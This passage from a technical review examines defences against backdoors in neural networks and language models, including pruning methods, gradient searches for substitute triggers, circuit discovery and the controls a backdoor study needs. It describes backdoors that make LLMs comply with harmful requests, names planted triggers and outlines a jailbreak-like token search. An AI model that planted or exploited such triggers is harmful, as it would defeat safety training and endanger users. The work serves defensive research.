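Clean accuracy was between 91% and 93% in every case. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best pruning strategy lowered the ASR by 10 points for sentence-structure triggers and 7 points for style triggers. But fine-tuning with a higher learning rate lowered it almost as much without removing any heads. Pruning was better by 1.6 points for one trigger and 0.1 for the other, while the results for the higher learning rate varied by almost 4 points between runs. Even removing random heads gave about 40% of the best strategy's improvement, although combining several models may have contributed.

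It is also unclear how much of the backdoor remains, because Chapagain and colleagues do not give the ASR before any defence or the error rate of an unpoisoned BERT on the altered reviews. A classifier trained on modern film reviews may misclassify a negative review written in biblical language even without a backdoor. The results therefore do not show that pruning removed the backdoors or that the backdoors depend on the removed heads. The defender also needs a lot of clean data, since fine-tuning used about 60,000 reviews.

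### Searching for a substitute trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, look for a substitute trigger before pruning. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It relies on their observation that the trigger makes the model's activations for a harmful prompt more similar to those for a harmless one.

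The search starts with three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful prompts. It changes these three tokens, $m$, to minimise

$$\sum_{x,\,y} \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(m \oplus x),\; f(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ a harmless one, $f$ the model's output, and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. At each step, gradients suggest replacements for each token. The method keeps those that lower the sum, tries a batch of random single replacements and continues with the best. It accepts the result as a substitute trigger if it makes the model comply often enough.

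The defender then runs the model on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the substitute trigger. Let $a$ be a neuron's average activation over the first two groups and $a'$ its average with the substitute. If both are positive, DeCNIP selects the neuron when

$$a' - a > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a' - a}{a} > \lambda.$$

In two of the three weight matrices of each MLP, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than $\eta$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\eta$ is 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. DeCNIP therefore selects a neuron whose activation goes from 4 to 6, but not one whose activation goes from 0.2 to 1.2, although the latter becomes six times as large. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1 instead of removing them.

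Li and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each with four different backdoors. The search used only 50 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the final test used 712 other harmful prompts. The next table gives averages over all 20 backdoored models. HumanEval measures how many programming problems a model solves on its first attempt. DeCNIP's ASR was measured with the original trigger, which the method was not given.

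| Defence | ASR | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 52% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 52.3% | 50% |
| CROW, which trains layers to be more consistent | 44.6% | 50% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | 37.9% | 51% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 11% |
| Head pruning with gradient scores | 31.1% | 16% |
| A general-purpose pruning method | 29.9% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 22.6% | 32% |
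| DeCNIP | 2.5% | 51% |

DeCNIP has by far the best combination of results. PURE and the gradient scores from Chapagain and colleagues do badly on programming, but this may be partly because Li and colleagues had to adapt both to models that write text. On the larger Llama-2-70B-chat, DeCNIP lowered the average ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

With the substitute triggers, Li and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.90%, a relative reduction of more than 95%. Their detailed results, however, give an average of about 3.35%. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the summary gives 0.01%, but the four individual results average 2.08%. With the higher average, the relative reduction is just under 95%, so the error makes little difference.

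The method is intended for defenders who do not know the trigger, but its search accepts a substitute only if it reaches 90% of the original trigger's ASR, a threshold those defenders cannot calculate. A fixed threshold might work as well, but Li and colleagues do not report testing one. The defence also takes its 50 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests that the researchers had used to plant at least two of the four backdoors. A real defender's prompts would probably be less similar to the attacker's.

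### Whether the substitute activates the backdoor

The substitute triggers look nothing like the planted ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the planted trigger was "Discussing OpenAI", the search found "courthouseinement below". Its attack success rate was 86.8%, compared with 86.5% for the planted trigger. In Gemma-2-9B, one substitute reached 56.7%, while the planted trigger reached 36.9%. Such strings could activate the backdoor in a different way, or they could be ordinary jailbreaks, which make a model comply whether or not it has a backdoor.

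Hughes and colleagues tested similar gradient searches on their models, and the searches found generic jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, even randomly chosen tokens had a median attack success rate (ASR) of 53%, so making such a model comply is weak evidence that a string is related to the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a lookup that tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. However, they had added the trigger to the list, so a defender could repeat this only if the trigger was among the candidates, which a long phrase or a writing style would not be.

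They also propose a measure that separates most jailbreaks from planted triggers. They first measure how strongly the model's internal activations point towards refusal, and call this $B$. They then calculate how much a change in the prompt $x$ alters the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

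Here $x_c$ is the prompt with a candidate token added, $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it, and the subscript "op" means the largest effect in any direction. Nearly all planted triggers had a ratio $\rho$ of at most 0.80, while most other tokens with a high ASR had a higher ratio. Applying this test to DeCNIP's substitutes would help show which kind they are.

Li and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can also work, which they offer as evidence that triggers are not unique. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the trigger "BadMagic" succeeded on 35 of 50 harmful prompts, and the fragment "gic" succeeded on 16. But they don't report success rates for unrelated words or for prompts without a trigger. If an unrelated word such as "table" also succeeded on 16 prompts, the result for "gic" would reflect a general weakening of the model's refusals.

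Still, damping the neurons found with the substitutes nearly eliminated the response to the planted triggers. The substitutes and the planted triggers must therefore overcome refusal partly through the same mechanism, which could be the backdoor itself or something that any jailbreak uses. Running the method on a model without a backdoor and testing it against ordinary jailbreaks would distinguish these possibilities, but Li and colleagues do not report this control.

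The selected neurons also support the model's ordinary abilities. When Li and colleagues removed them, Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.5% of the programming problems, compared with 47.9% when the neurons kept a tenth of their strength. For Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. At a tenth of their strength, the neurons could apparently still support ordinary text but not the response to the trigger. The selection rule may contribute to this overlap, because the threshold $\eta$ favours neurons with large activations, which may matter for almost everything the model writes.

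DeCNIP damps between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, but this range does not measure the size of the backdoor. Li and colleagues varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ across models to keep the share of damped neurons in what they considered a reasonable range. Other values would have given a different share, possibly with a similar ASR.

### Waiting for a triggered input

A defender can also wait for a user to submit an input containing the trigger. The defence in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* monitors a model in use for inputs that make many attention heads attend to the prompt in almost the same way. It assumes such an input may contain the trigger and uses it to find the heads responsible for the backdoor. The defender does not need to know which part of the input is the trigger, but cannot repair the model until the attacker has used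 the backdoor at least once.

Each head gets a safety score

$$S_h = 1 - \left[\,0.7\,\max_{j \neq h} \cos(A_h, A_j) + 0.3\,\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right],$$

where $A_h$ describes the head's attention and $G_h$ how strongly the error depends on its output. A head whose attention is almost identical to another's (0.99) and whose influence is half the maximum gets a score of about 0.16. Heads below 0.3 count as suspicious, and those above 0.7 as safe. The method trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average attention of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, changing the suspicious heads much more slowly than the rest.

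For text classification, the defence lowered the average ASR over five attacks and two datasets from 95% to 16% in BERT, and from 83% to 24% in Llama-2-7B. PURE, which deletes attention heads, lowered it to 26% and 38% respectively, and Fine-Pruning to 30% and 45%. When the models generated free text, the defence left ASRs between 9% and 26%. The experiments measure how well the defence repairs a model after finding a triggered input, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

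Imitating the safe heads accounts for most of the reduction in ASR, but it also lowers clean accuracy. With the BadNets attack on film reviews, this step alone lowered BERT's ASR from 99.7% to 18.4% and its clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 53.4%. The two steps together gave an ASR of 11.2% and a clean accuracy of 91.1%. The suspicious heads therefore also carry information for the clean task, as DeCNIP's neurons do, and the model needs further training to recover the lost accuracy.

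### Why the methods disagree about the size of a backdoor

DeCNIP disables backdoors by weakening about 0.1% of a model's neurons, while some of the backdoors in ToxScreen still have some effect after pruning removes half of the attention heads. Both results can hold for the same backdoor because they measure different things.

Suppose that a backdoor consists of ten neurons, each of which has to work. A mask that removes 10% of all neurons at random leaves the backdoor intact with a probability of $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. Now suppose that the model has five such groups of ten, any one of which is enough. The probability that at least one group survives is

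$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{10})^5 \approx 88\%.$$

The second backdoor is five times as large and much harder to remove by chance. But someone who knows where the groups are can disable it by removing one neuron from each group, a total of five of its 50 neurons. This backdoor therefore looks tiny under targeted pruning, even though untargeted pruning makes it look widely distributed.

This is also a problem for the hypothesis that Hughes and colleagues tested. Random pruning at 50% sparsity removes about half of the neurons behind every ability, however few or many there are. Which ability fails first depends mainly on what share of its neurons each can lose. When pruning removes the smallest weights instead, weight size also matters, because a compact backdoor with large weights could outlast a general ability that depends on many small ones. Neither kind of pruning directly measures how many neurons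 a backdoor uses.

Targeted methods have the opposite bias, because they look for places where a small change has a large effect and their settings limit how many neurons they select. Finding a small set of neurons shows that the backdoor has a weak point, but most of the backdoor may lie elsewhere. The search may also find the wrong mechanism when it starts from a substitute trigger.

All of DeCNIP's tests use harmful requests, where the backdoor has to overcome the model's refusal, and other jailbreaks may act on the same neurons. A sentiment backdoor instead changes the tone of answers the model would have given anyway. DeCNIP searches for tokens that make the model treat a harmful prompt like a harmless one, so the search has no obvious starting point for sentiment steering, where the prompts are already harmless.

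## Whether pruning finds a backdoor subnetwork or creates one

A search that starts from a substitute trigger may find the wrong mechanism. Even with the real trigger, a search may create a backdoor subnetwork instead of finding one, because choosing which weights to keep changes what the network computes. Trying many masks and keeping one whose subnetwork responds to the trigger uses data to adjust the network, as training does. The resulting subnetwork may respond to the trigger even if the full network did so in another way, or not at all. The best evidence that a search can create behaviour comes from networks with random weights, which contain no learned behaviour to find.

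### Masks over random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained a small digit classifier and built a mask that keeps the weights that were large after training. They then applied this mask to the network's original random weights. The untrained network classified about 10% of MNIST digits correctly with no mask or a random one, and nearly 40% with this mask. A mask that keeps large weights whose sign did not change during training raised this to about 80%. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign gave 86%.

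They explain these results by describing masking as a form of training. Magnitude pruning removes weights that end up near zero, and many of these were already moving towards zero. Suppose two weights start at 0.3, and training takes one to 0.02 and the other to 0.8. The mask sets the first to zero, close to its trained value, and leaves the second at 0.3. Masking therefore makes part of the change that training would have made.

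To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues changed what happens to pruned weights in the lottery ticket procedure. Freezing them at their starting values instead of zeroing them usually gave worse networks. When they zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training and froze the others at their starting values, the networks did about as well as with ordinary pruning at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen pruned weights worked much worse.

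They also trained masks directly. Each weight gets an adjustable number that sets the probability of keeping it, and training changes only these numbers. The table gives test accuracies for masks over the original random weights. Rescaling means multiplying the weights in each layer to compensate for those the mask removes.

| Network and data | Mask from weight sizes and signs | Trained mask | Trained mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
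|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to much larger networks. Their method gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring weights in every layer. For the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, each training step changes the score as follows:

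$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v}\, Z_u\, w_{uv}.$$

Here $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the step size. The score rises if the weight pushes the input of $v$ in the direction that lowers the error. A weight outside the current subnetwork can therefore enter it later. Like SafeSeek, the method uses the straight-through estimator, but it does so on untrained weights.

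In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, a subnetwork containing 30% of the weights classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This matches a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights (21.8 million against 20.6 million). The random weights within each layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, the accuracy was 67.95%, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. Ramanujan and colleagues trained neither the weights nor the batch normalisation, so the subnetwork's accuracy came entirely from the mask, which selects the weights to keep.

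This effect can occur without removing weights. The method in *Slot Machines* (2021) chooses one of several fixed random values for each connection. A digit classifier reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist with a short probability argument. Let $q$ be the probability that one particular subnetwork of a random network performs well, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. If they were independent, the probability that none performs well would be

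$$(1-q)^S.$$

As the network gets wider, $S$ grows so quickly that this probability approaches zero, however small $q$ is. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for finite networks, in which a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network with bounded weights.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Rajput and colleagues, 2020) showed that the random network can be much smaller than the first proof required. It approximates each desired weight with a sum of random ones. For example, the five numbers 0.81, −0.37, 0.24, −0.66 and 0.09 have 32 subsets. If the desired weight is 0.5, keeping all but −0.37 gives 0.48. Each additional random number doubles the number of subsets, so the number of weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

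### Counting the masks

A Trojan ticket keeps far fewer weights than these subnetworks do, but the number of possible masks is still enormous. Suppose that a network has 270,000 weights, about as many as ResNet-20, and a mask keeps 135 of them. The number of such masks is

$$\binom{270{,}000}{135} \approx 2^{1{,}670}.$$

For comparison, consider rules of the form "output this class if this exact patch is in this position". A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 colour values with 256 levels each, and it fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. With ten target classes, the number of different rules is

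$$256^{75} \times 784 \times 10 \approx 2^{613}.$$

There are therefore vastly more masks than exact patch rules. A detector that tolerates small differences in colour would need to distinguish even fewer cases. By this count, a mask could in principle specify a trigger even if the weights contain no information about it.

The count is only an upper limit on how many different functions masking a fixed set of weights can produce, because many masks give the same function. For example, most random masks of this size remove every weight in the first layer of ResNet-20, so the output is the same for every image. Whether any of the other masks implements a particular trigger rule depends on the weights.

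The expected number of masks that implement the rule depends on $q$, the probability that a random mask of this size does so. For the same number of possible masks, $q = 2^{-1{,}660}$ gives about 1,024 suitable masks, while $q = 2^{-1{,}680}$ gives about 0.001, so there would probably be none. Nobody appears to have measured $q$ for a trigger rule, which leaves the probability argument incomplete.

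The experiments with random weights do not settle this either. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the share of weights kept between 10% and 90%, and got the best accuracy between 30% and 70%. They attribute the poor results at the low end to too few weights. A ticket with 0.05% of the weights keeps a share 200 times smaller than their smallest subnetworks did, although recognising one patch is also much easier than recognising ten kinds of object.

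Even if a suitable mask exists, a given search may not reach it. Magnitude pruning of a finished network yields exactly one mask at each sparsity, apart from ties, so picking the best of 34 sparsities means choosing among 34 masks, not $2^{1{,}670}$. A search that adjusts every mask entry can reach far more. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, SafeSeek's circuit keeps 1.7% of about 1.4 million neurons, and there are roughly $2^{170{,}000}$ masks of that size. The search used only 100 examples, which limits the information it had about the trigger but not how freely it could combine existing neurons to fit those examples.

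### How the risk depends on the procedure

Pruning is least likely to create a backdoor when it is applied to a finished network by weight magnitude, without further training. The trigger can then influence the mask only through the trained weights. If the subnetwork responds selectively to the trigger, those weights already supported that response. The subnetwork could still behave differently inside the full network, where other weights might suppress its response, as in the pruning-activated attacks.

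Choosing among several sparsities adds a small risk of a false result. Suppose that ten heavily pruned networks each assign every image to a single class, chosen at random from ten. The probability that at least one of them chooses the target class is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Networks from successive rounds are not independent, so the true probability will differ. But a researcher who searches such a series for a high ASR has a good chance of finding one even if there is no backdoor. Measuring the untriggered target rate would show that the high ASR did not come from a backdoor.

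Iterative pruning is more likely to create a backdoor subnetwork if every round trains the remaining weights on poisoned data, because those weights can relearn the trigger after pruning has removed the part of the original network that responded to it.

Masks trained on triggered examples carry the highest risk of creating a backdoor instead of finding one, because the training rewards the behaviour that the researcher reports. SafeSeek's objective also rewards separation from the clean subgraph. Unlike retraining, training a mask keeps the weights at their original values, which is an advantage, but the experiments with random weights show that this does not guarantee the behaviour was there before.

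If masking is a form of training, SafeSeek's search for a mask that removes a backdoor may act like fine-tuning against it. The search trains the clean subgraph to give normal answers to triggered prompts, so it could remove neurons that play no part in the backdoor but whose absence happens to counteract it. By contrast, Adversarial Neuron Pruning fits its mask to clean images alone, so its search cannot reward a response to the real trigger.

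### What this means for Trojan tickets

Chen and colleagues used iterative pruning with poisoned data throughout. For CIFAR-10, they trained each network for 200 epochs on a set with 500 stamped images, so each round included about 100,000 presentations of stamped images. Resetting the surviving weights to their epoch 3 values removed most of the effect of the previous round's training, which the next round then replaced. The winning Trojan ticket's weights therefore come from a network that had 174 weights when its last training run began, not from the original dense network.

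The ticket may also contain trained numbers other than the 139 weights left after the last pruning step. Batch normalisation gives each channel a trained scale and shift, which pruning programs often leave alone. A standard ResNet-20 has 688 convolutional output channels and therefore 1,376 such numbers, about ten times the number of weights in the ticket. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they pruned the scales and shifts. Where no weights remain, a shift only adds a constant, but such constants can determine which class a damaged network predicts by default.

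One-step magnitude pruning also produced winning Trojan tickets, which is the best reply to this objection. This method trains the dense network once and removes nearly all the weights together, so there are no intermediate rounds in which a small network could learn the trigger again. If Chen and colleagues tested the pruned network without further training, its remaining weights have the same values as in the dense network. A selective response to the trigger would then be good evidence that pruning had found an existing backdoor subnetwork.

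The strength of this reply depends on whether the one-step tickets were fine-tuned after pruning and on their untriggered target rate. Chen and colleagues describe pruning in general as a cycle that ends with fine-tuning, but do not make clear whether these tickets skipped that stage. They also don't report the untriggered target rate, so a preference for the target class could again explain the high ASR. SNIP's success shows that learning after pruning, the second explanation the objection needs, is possible at this sparsity.

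A direct test would apply the final mask from iterative pruning to the trained weights of the dense network from the first round. If the resulting subnetwork output the target class when the trigger was present and rarely did so otherwise, the dense network must have held a usable backdoor in those weights. A failure would be less informative, because the remaining weights might need small adjustments after the others are removed.

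Applying the same mask to the untrained starting weights would show how much the mask contributes. Zhou and colleagues found that winning tickets trained almost as well with new starting values as with the original ones, provided that each weight kept its original sign. A Trojan ticket with new values might therefore fail to learn the backdoor because its signs were random, so there is reason to run that control both with random signs and with the original signs.

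### Tests from circuit discovery

In research on language models, a circuit is a part of the model that carries out a particular task. Searches for circuits raise the same question of whether the method finds the circuit or creates it, and researchers have developed several ways to test the results.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ACDC on tasks for which earlier researchers had already worked out a circuit. ACDC goes through the connections between a model's components, from the output back to the input, and removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's predictions. In one task, a small language model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had previously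 identified all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also tested subnetwork probing, which trains a mask for accuracy and sparsity. Its inventors used it to find what linguistic information a model contains, and added a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Conmy and colleagues removed this classifier and trained the mask to reproduce the full model's predictions. They also replaced the outputs of masked components with outputs from a different prompt rather than with zeros.

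On two tiny models built to run a known program, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced component outputs with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with outputs from other prompts. On other tasks, the results depended strongly on which other prompts supplied the replacements. A search can therefore miss a known circuit because of how it switches components off.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, apply the results on random weights directly to circuits. They warn that with zeros or averages, the pruning process "might simply learn a new solution". Their method runs two prompts of the same length, one that calls for the behaviour and one that calls for a different answer. Each unit's output is then

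$$h = m\, h_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $h_{\text{clean}}$ is its output for the first prompt, $h_{\text{corrupted}}$ its output for the second, and $m$ its mask entry.

For a backdoor, the first prompt could contain the trigger and the second a harmless phrase of the same length. If every mask entry were 0, the model would give its normal answer, and if every entry were 1, it would show the backdoor. In a model without a backdoor, the two prompts should produce similar outputs in most units, so the mask could change little. Some risk remains, because the masked model still combines outputs that would never occur together in normal use.

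Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, defend testing a circuit with the outputs of the rest of the model set to zero. They argue that replacing those outputs with ones from a similar prompt preserves information about the task, so a circuit can appear to work only because the rest of the model contributes to its performance. When they tested earlier circuits with everything else set to zero, performance often fell almost to chance. The rest of the model still did the task adequately without the circuit.

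Testing the rest of the model in this way shows whether the circuit is complete. Their own method, DiscoGP, includes this test in its training. With $p_{\text{rest}}$ for the predictions of the model without the circuit and $K$ possible answers, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log p_{\text{rest}}(y_k \mid x_i),$$

which is smallest when the rest of the model considers all answers equally likely. But once a search has optimised for this result, the result is no longer independent evidence that the circuit was complete. A mask might also achieve it by damaging the rest of the model. For backdoors, one should therefore check that the rest of the model loses the backdoor and keeps its clean accuracy.

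Yu and colleagues describe such a test for SafeSeek, but their published backdoor results come from removing the neurons outside the clean subgraph. Those neurons are mostly different from the ones in the Llama refusal circuit. Removing the circuit itself from the full model would show whether the model depends on it.

High accuracy shows that a circuit can do a task, but not that it does the task as the full model does. Haider and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 on naming the recipient in a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to", after an introduction that mentions Juana and Kristi. The DiscoGP circuit chose correctly in 93.1% of cases and Haider and colleagues' own circuit in 95.8%. But the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's was 6.69 for DiscoGP and 0.47 for the other circuit, where zero means identical predictions. Some divergence is to be expected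 from DiscoGP, because it trains its mask only on the preferred answer.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such comparisons into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they tested, those deliberately built into models met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

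Each search returns one circuit, but even a small circuit that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. SafeSeek's results for the Llama refusal backdoor similarly show that different masks can remove the same backdoor. Besides the masks over neurons alone and heads alone, a third mask removes 1.37% of the heads together with 0.59% of the neurons, and leaves an ASR of 0.8%.

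### Controls for a backdoor subnetwork

A convincing study of a backdoor subnetwork would include six controls:

- The researchers train a matching network without poisoned data and repeat the whole procedure on it. If the procedure fits a mask to triggered examples, it should do the same here. A backdoor subnetwork in this network must come from the procedure.
- They repeat the search in the backdoored network with a trigger that never appeared in training, such as a different patch or phrase. If the search works equally well for both triggers, its success with the planted one says little about the weights.
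- They compare the mask with random masks that keep equally many units in each layer. If $b$ of $N$ random masks do at least as well, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$, so at least 19 random masks are necessary to reach 5%.
- They test the subnetwork on inputs that neither the training nor the mask search used. Zhou and colleagues saw considerable overfitting when they trained masks for their larger CIFAR-10 networks, so a mask can memorise examples too.
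- They measure the untriggered target rate after pruning.
- They remove the subnetwork from the original network without retraining it. The ASR should fall, and clean accuracy should not.

These controls differ in how well they detect a mask that has created the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, and these masks did far better than random ones and worked on test images not used in training. They would therefore pass both the random-mask and the unused-image controls. A mask trained to respond only to a trigger could also pass the check on the untriggered target rate. The matching clean network and the untrained trigger test directly for creation, and removal from the original network tests whether the original behaviour depended on the same parts.

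SafeSeek also searched Llama for the circuit behind ordinary refusals, which nobody planted, and found one with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. On its own, this circuit produced no harmful answers in two tests, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it is sufficient to enforce safety. But a subnetwork that can no longer write coherent text would also produce no harmful answers. Testing their conclusion would require counting actual refusals and checking that the circuit does not also refuse harmless requests, which is the counterpart of measuring the untriggered target rate.

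The table shows which controls four of the main studies ran. It omits held-out inputs, the most common control. Chen and colleagues and Wu and Wang used separate test images, and SafeSeek's tests include prompts from a different dataset. "No" means the main published results do not include the control.

| Control | Trojan tickets | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | SafeSeek | ToxScreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
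| Matching clean network | Yes, pruned on clean data | For sensitivity to weight changes only | No | Trained but not pruned |
| Trigger that never appeared in training | No | No | No | In unpruned models only |
| Random masks of equal size | Yes, perhaps unequal within layers | No | No | Yes, without separate results |
| Untriggered target rate after pruning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Removal from the original network | No | Yes | Only of the neurons outside the clean subgraph, not of the circuit | Only of parts chosen by general pruning rules |

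The missing controls matter less for Adversarial Neuron Pruning than for the others because its search uses no triggered images and produces a network without the backdoor. That network's high clean accuracy also limits how often it can output the target class by mistake.

In the Trojan ticket experiments, the clean network was a useful check for false alarms, but Chen and colleagues pruned it using only clean data. The experiments therefore do not test whether repeated training on poisoned data could build a backdoor in a small subnetwork of a network that started without one. One could test this by taking the mask from a clean run and training the remaining weights on poisoned data.

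SafeSeek has the most complete results on how its subnetworks behave, but it lacks both controls that would directly test whether the search creates them. Training a pair of masks takes about half an hour, so Yu and colleagues could repeat the search on the original Llama model, and on the backdoored one with a nonsense phrase it was never trained on, in about an hour.

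## Whether a small subnetwork means the trigger uses spare parameters

Suppose that a backdoor subnetwork passes all these controls, so that the trained network really does hold a backdoor in a few weights. It is tempting to conclude that the backdoor sits in weights the clean task left over. Liu and colleagues argue in this direction when they write that the success of backdoor attacks implies "spare learning capacity" in the attacked networks. The full argument has four steps:

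1. A small subnetwork produces the backdoor on its own.
2. The full network uses the same weights to produce it.
3. The clean task does not need these weights.
4. The backdoor could form only because these weights were free.

The controls test whether the full network uses the weights that pruning finds. Even if it does, it may also use them for the clean task. And even if the clean task doesn't require them, the backdoor might still have formed in a network with no spare parameters.

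"Spare" can also describe either weights or capacity. A weight is spare if the network classifies clean inputs equally well without it, while a network has spare capacity if it can learn more than the clean task. Guo and colleagues' hidden networks show that a network can have spare capacity even when it uses every weight.

### A backdoor in two neurons

In a very small network, one can check each step by hand. Let the feature $a$ be +1 for inputs of class "+" and −1 for inputs of class "−", and let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The network computes

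$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 3t), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2.$$

It outputs "+" if the score is positive and "−" otherwise.

| $a$ | $t$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | + |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | − |
| +1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | + |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | + |

The network classifies both clean inputs correctly, and the trigger forces the output "+". The network has five weights: from $a$ and $t$ to $h_1$, from $a$ to $h_2$, and from each neuron to the score. The next table gives the effect of removing some of them.

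| What remains | Clean accuracy | ASR | Untriggered target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the weights from $t$ to $h_1$ and from $h_1$ to the score | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everything except the neuron $h_1$ | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except the weight from $t$ to $h_1$ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except the neuron $h_2$ | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two weights in the second row form the kind of subnetwork that a winning Trojan ticket is supposed to be. It keeps the backdoor, responds only to the trigger and has chance accuracy on clean inputs. But the clean task also depends on $h_1$, since no other neuron can make the score positive. Pruning whole neurons would therefore suggest that the backdoor and the clean task are inseparable, even though removing a single weight could separate them.

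Removing both of the subnetwork's weights also ruins clean accuracy, because the clean task needs the weight from $h_1$ to the score. The subnetwork is therefore sufficient and necessary for the backdoor, but not separate from the weights the clean task uses. The network has a spare neuron, $h_2$, but the backdoor does not use it.

The weight from $t$ is easy to separate because the trigger has its own input, which is always zero on clean data. But a patch on a photograph covers pixels that ordinary photographs also use. To imitate this, suppose the network receives $u = a + 2t$ instead of $t$, and computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5u - 0.5a)$. Since $1.5u - 0.5a = a + 3t$, all the values in the first table stay the same.

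No mask can now remove the backdoor and keep clean accuracy at 100%. To classify $a = +1$ correctly, the mask has to keep the weight from $u$ to $h_1$ and the one from $h_1$ to the score. Adding the trigger to an input with $a = -1$ then makes $h_1$ at least 1.5 and $h_2$ at most 1, so the output is "+". Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ in whether pruning can remove the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Retraining could still remove the backdoor from this network by changing the values of its weights.

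### Which weights the clean task can do without

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) report a real case like the first version of the example. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 7 and 1, with a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the lower right corner as the trigger. Poisoning gave the pixels in that corner large weights. Handwritten digits rarely reach the corner, so these weights have almost no effect on clean images and are spare in the simplest sense.

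It is less clear that this holds for Trojan tickets. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy doesn't drop until about 90% of the weights have been pruned, so the clean task doesn't require those weights. The ticket's 139 weights all come from the remaining 10%, about 27,000 weights, which the clean task requires at least collectively. A few hundred of these could still serve only the backdoor.

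The ticket's low clean accuracy does not show whether the trigger uses spare parameters, because hardly any set of 139 weights could classify ten kinds of object. A better test would be to remove the ticket's weights from the 90%-sparse network, where few other weights could take over their function, and then measure clean accuracy.

Some backdoors have to use the clean task's weights. In Liu and colleagues' speech attack, the trigger makes the network output the digit after the one spoken, so a subnetwork that produces this backdoor must recognise digits. Pruning dormant neurons nevertheless disabled most of the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. The pruning probably removed the part that signals the trigger's presence and left the digit recognition that the backdoor also used.

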